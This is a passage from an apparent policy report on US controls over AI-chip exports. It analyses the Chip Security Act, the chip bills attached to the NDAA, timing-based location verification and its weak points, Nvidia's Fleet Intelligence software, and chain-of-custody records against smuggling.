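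Chinese companies can rent chips at many small sites, each below the limit. Ten unlinked data centres with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500 chips. This would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would make them "linked". It would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer users separately. The rule is therefore better at slowing the training of large models than at limiting their use.

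The data centre control may also encourage smuggling. Renting servers in Malaysia or Japan gave Chinese companies a largely lawful way to use Nvidia's best chips. Some companies that lose this access will turn to Huawei's chips, but others may offer more for smuggled B300 servers. A higher black-market price would give thieves and diverters more reason to steal and divert chips. BIS could watch that price for an early sign that the rule is pushing customers towards smugglers.

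## The Chip Security Act, custody records and checks on where a chip is

The November rule requires exporters to find out who will use their chips, but it gives BIS no routine way to check that the chips stay where the buyer installed them. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in December 2026, would require a way to check this for AI chips outside the United States. News reports differ on whether the act makes location tracking compulsory. The original bill of May 2025 required tracking, but the 2026 versions make it one option among several.

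### What the bill covers

The *Chip Security Act*, sponsored by the Michigan Republican Huizenga (2025), defines the goods it covers by their US export control codes. The list includes 3A090 and 4A090, the usual codes for AI chips and servers, as well as 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for equally powerful chips and computers that BIS already controlled for another reason.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a revised text of 28 June 2026, does not direct the Commerce Department to cover chips inside the United States, or products neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. It places no duties on foundries unless they also designed the chip, so it would have done nothing about the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

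For the chips it does cover, exporters would need a "chip security mechanism". The term is broad:

| Mechanism | What it involves | How a diverter might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved site | Replicas, or real servers borrowed for the day |
| Attestation | A trusted company confirms that it can account for every chip | A false statement |
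| Location signal | The chip answers a message from a trusted server, which times the reply | Leaving the chip offline |
| Physical security | Not spelled out, but could include locks and seals | Help from an insider |

Attestation is meant mainly for American companies and their subsidiaries, although Commerce can accept other companies it considers reliable. An American company would have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. A large cloud company that runs its own data centres could do this fairly easily.

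Commerce may require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. For example, it could accept an attestation from Microsoft and demand location signals from a new company in Malaysia.

### Whether location tracking is compulsory

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable, citing a press release from the House Select Committee on China, reported that the bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification. ZDNet Korea (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported that the bill did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

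Bloomberg's account fits the text of the committee's version. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It lists periodic audits as one such mechanism, so Commerce could comply without tracking any chip electronically. The press release would have accurately described the 2025 draft.

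Commerce could still choose to require location signals. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware, so Commerce would probably rely on software or on firmware, the built-in code that runs a device. But the amendment does not forbid Commerce from requiring such changes, and it leaves BIS's other enforcement powers as they are.

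### How the bill changed

The move away from compulsory tracking began in the summer of 2025. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days and specified a mechanism that "permits location verification". Another redraft from that summer, also posted by the committee, already listed periodic site audits.

| | May 2025 draft | House committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
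|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has been diverted | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
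| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Negotiators had not released the final text by 3 December 2026. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that people familiar with the talks said the bill had undergone "minimal changes". They did not say which wording the negotiators had started from, so it is unclear whether reporting diversion will be compulsory.

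If the president signed the June version of the bill on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by 18 July 2027, propose regulations by 16 September and issue a final rule by 20 December. The final rule could require only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law. Commerce could not require anything invented later until after the study of stronger mechanisms, due in December 2028, and would then have up to two years to do so.

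### Reporting duties and the waiver

The 2025 draft required an exporter with a licence or other authorization to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so an exporter that never checked would have had nothing to report. The draft also might not have covered Super Micro's sales to Company-1, because they needed no licence.

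The 2026 versions set a lower threshold for reporting. The exporter would have to report when a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report. This is a much better rule for catching smugglers, because someone who has taken a server to China is unlikely to send back credible information about it. But under the June amendment, the final rule only "may include" this duty.

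Commerce could waive any of the bill's requirements after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips free of such requirements. Congress would get 30 days' notice, with detailed figures to support the decision.

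Commerce might use evidence such as Huawei's sales figures. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures cover China, where US rules already bar Nvidia's best chips, so they do not show that security mechanisms drive customers away from American companies. Sales that American companies lost in Malaysia or the Gulf would be better evidence.

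### The defence bill package

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In July 2026 the House approved its version by 219 to 206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that Senate leaders planned to add three chip bills through a package of amendments. That plan may explain why later accounts differ. In early November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version already contained all three. On 23 November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described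 the ban on exporting powerful chips as still a proposed amendment and noted that the House version had nothing comparable.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have left the United States. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. If the bill passes, the restriction on remote use could settle some of the doubt about whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals. The MATCH Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose American controls beyond US borders.

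On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the NDAA, according to Eastland. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree, since House and Senate leaders already had. Congress still had to vote on the NDAA. The White House can seek changes at this stage, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove another chip bill from the package.

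### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Location verification relies on the time a message takes to travel. It needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place and a chip that holds a secret key. The manufacturer puts the key inside the processor and keeps a matching public key, which can be used to check the chip's signatures but not to create them.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and records the time.
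2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and uses the public key to check which chip signed it.
4. It works out the greatest distance the message could have covered in that time.

The number is random so that nobody can record an old reply and play it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the message has to go both ways, so:

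greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, even if it signed the message instantly and the cable were perfectly straight. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen and also Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

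Bends in the cables, network equipment and the signing itself all add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling. If a chip in Johor took 40 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the landmark. That range includes Shenzhen, so the test could not show which of the two places the chip was in. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. One fast enough reply rules out Shenzhen, because a chip there could not reply that quickly.

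A smuggler could try to get a faster reply than cable allows by sending the signal by radio, which travels through air at nearly 300,000 km a second. The fastest possible reply from Shenzhen would then take about 17 milliseconds. The test should therefore assume this higher speed. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

Putting an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for the chip would not help the smuggler either. That computer does not have the secret key, so it would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The smuggler would need to extract the key from the processor or deceive the landmark. If the key were on a removable part, the smuggler could leave that part in Singapore, so the key belongs inside the processor.

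### Where the method is weak

The test works much better in Singapore than in Taiwan. Taipei is only about 250 km from Fuzhou on the Chinese coast, so a chip in Fuzhou could in theory answer a landmark in Taipei in:

2 × 250 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0025 seconds, or 2.5 milliseconds

A genuine chip in Taipei could take that long to sign the message and send it through network equipment. Putting the landmark inside the data centre would shorten the network delay, but someone would have to make sure the data centre's staff did not tamper with the landmark or take it to China with the chips.

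A circle of 1,000 km around Singapore also covers much of Malaysia and Indonesia. The test can show that a server is outside China but not that it is still at the declared address, so BIS would need another check to detect an unlicensed transfer between two companies in the region.

Each reply proves only where the chip was at that moment. The owner can unplug it an hour later and put it on a plane. The test also does not reveal who is using the chip, so every server at the Osaka data centre whose capacity Tencent reportedly rents would have passed.

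Location checks would have been very effective against the staged audits of Company-1, because a replica has no key and cannot sign anything. A landmark can also test every chip, whereas an inspector has time for only a sample. Company-1 could have claimed that the servers were in storage, but it would then have had to explain why it kept buying more.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia does not charge for the software, according to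 Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

The customer installs a small program on each server. The program collects data about the chips but cannot change anything on them, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Its source code is public. Nvidia estimates where chips are from this data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

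For Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software also offers cryptographic proof that the parts are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. TecnoAndroid does not list this feature for older Hopper chips, such as the H100s and H200s in the Operation Gatekeeper and Super Micro cases. A report from a Hopper server may therefore depend more on the honesty of its operator.

Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, and there appears to be no public, independent test of how well the software resists cheating. If Nvidia's own server measures the delay, the arithmetic above applies. But if the program on the customer's machine measures it and sends in the result, a dishonest customer could change the number.

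Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement will add more, but it applies only to neoclouds, which might not include companies in other lines of business, such as the reseller Flying Tiger. Nvidia has also promised physical checks after delivery, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer whose chips stop reporting.

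### What a custody record would add

A chip on a pallet has no power, so it cannot respond to a landmark. Most of the diversions in this report happened while servers were still in boxes, so location verification alone would have revealed them only when the chips failed to appear. Battery-powered trackers can follow a pallet, but a smuggler who owns the goods can remove the trackers. A chain-of-custody record, in which someone confirms the goods at every handover, could cover part of this gap.

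| Handover | What to record | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker to freight forwarder | Serial numbers of the server, board and chips, plus the seal number | Someone swapped the machine later |
| Forwarder to airline | Weight, seal number, time and the name of the person who accepts the pallet | Theft or repacking before the flight |
| Arrival and customs | The same details, with both customs declaration numbers | A false description, or a switch in a free zone |
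| Truck to data centre | A count by data centre staff rather than the buyer | Delivery to a warehouse instead |
| Installation | The first signed reply from every chip | Servers that nobody ever switched on |

The custody record works best against theft, because everyone except the thief wants it to be accurate. It would show which company had the goods last and when they should have reached the next one. Diversion is harder to catch. In the Super Micro case, every entry would have been true until Company-1 took delivery. Someone independent of the buyer therefore has to confirm the last two handovers, and a signed reply from the chip is better evidence than the signature of an employee who may be involved in the scheme.

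US law does not require such a record today. The EAR require exporters to keep sales and shipping documents for five years, but not to log who held the goods at each step. Sellers can require more in their contracts, but the published accounts of the Keelung sale do not mention any duty to record handovers.

The June amendment comes closest to a custody rule. It would let Commerce keep a register of covered chips, with the location and current user of each one, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing chips for export. The 2025 draft let Commerce ask only those with a licence or other authorization, which would probably have left out trucking companies and warehouses.

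In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees for the March version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could run a register but could not also visit the sites. The $12 million covers writing the rules, processing licences and preparing reports, but not what exporters would spend on audits or software, because the budget office treats those as conditions of a licence.

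### Turning a missed date into an alarm

A record of handovers helps stop diversion only if someone notices missing entries. Before a server ships, the buyer could declare an installation date. Suppose the date is 1 March and the contract allows two weeks' grace. If the chips have not responded to a landmark server by 15 March, the seller calls the data centre and holds the next delivery. If they still have not responded a week later, the seller sends an inspector and informs BIS.

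In the Keelung case, 16 servers left for China on 20 January 2026. If the contract had required servers to respond to a location check within 30 days of delivery, the deadline for those 16 would have passed by 19 February at the latest. Super Micro could then have withheld the last 64 servers, which it delivered in March. That would have kept only eight more servers out of China, because Taiwanese officials stopped 56 of the 64 anyway, and the 66 servers from the earlier lots had already left or were about to.

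It could have done far more against Company-1, which bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. If the purchases were spread evenly and an alarm had stopped deliveries 45 days after the first, Company-1 could have received at most:

$2.5 billion ÷ 730 × 45 = $154 million

The purchases were uneven, and some of the servers may not have been diverted. Still, the buyer in a long-running scheme depends on the next delivery, and a missed date gives the seller a reason to withhold it.

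Some honest buyers will miss their dates too, for example because their data centre is still under construction. The seller could avoid most of these false alarms by keeping the servers until the site has power. Machines also break down after installation. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline on a given day, a system that raised an alarm for each chip would raise 1,000 alarms. It would make more sense to raise an alarm only after a whole server had been offline for a week or two. The amendment allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report.

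### Feasibility and the cost to American companies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

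Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence that some form of location check is feasible. The association has a stronger argument when it calls the technology untested, because a monitoring tool's use by willing customers doesn't show how well it would resist a smuggler. But its objection is somewhat weaker now that the bill allows audits and attestations, which companies already know how to carry out.

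The former congressman in Townhall has a broader objection. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the US rules. He fears that chip buyers will avoid American products too.

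The risk is real, but the satellite rules placed a heavy burden on every sale, whereas an honest data centre might need only to run a free program or admit an auditor. The bill could even help sellers, because it asks Commerce to recommend looser export controls for chips that have security mechanisms. A Malaysian company, for example, might get a licence faster by agreeing to location checks. This benefit is far from certain, because Commerce does not have to adopt its own recommendations.

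### Predictable audits and long deadlines

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, complains, conversely, that the bill is too weak. She points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and that a company with enough notice can move evidence before the auditors arrive. She notes that nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. The staging of replicas in the Super Micro case supports her argument.

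The word "periodic" allows surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. Combining the mechanisms is an even better safeguard. Location signals would test all running chips, and visits would cover the sites where chips do not respond.

Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which could delay stronger mechanisms until about four years after the bill becomes law. These are upper limits, so Commerce can move faster, but it has to consult the public first. A rushed rule could also lock in a method that smugglers quickly learn to defeat. For shipments that need a licence, BIS can already attach conditions, so it could now ask buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for signed replies from their chips.

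Her objection to the optional register is harder to answer. Commerce "may", but need not, keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Without one, each exporter might know about its own sales, but nobody could see that a single buyer had ordered from five of them. A register would attract hackers, and foreign governments may dislike Washington holding a list of their data centres, but protecting the data well, and perhaps recording only the site and the company, would be a better response than having no register.

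### Fears of back doors

Any feature that lets an outsider query a chip could contain a flaw that hackers exploit. Foreign customers may also suspect that it is a back door, a hidden way into the system that the US government could use to spy on them or switch their machines off. The 2025 draft gave them some reason to worry, because it would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them remotely.

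The June amendment omits that instruction. It says instead that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. It would also require Commerce to study whether stronger mechanisms might create new vulnerabilities.

A location check does not need access to a customer's data, because the chip only has to sign a random number. Fleet Intelligence collects considerably more. Outsiders can inspect the program that runs on the customer's server, but the service that receives the data belongs to Nvidia. The operator of a government data centre could reasonably refuse to send such information abroad, but might accept a program that only replied to landmark servers, or a visit from an auditor.

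Without a kill switch, a smuggled chip keeps working. Its new owner in China can disconnect it from the landmark and train models on it, and the seller can only cut off the company that bought it. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A stolen or smuggled chip would then be worth much less. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a lawful data centre, by mistake or in a political dispute, and foreign buyers would have good reason to look for chips that don't need a licence.
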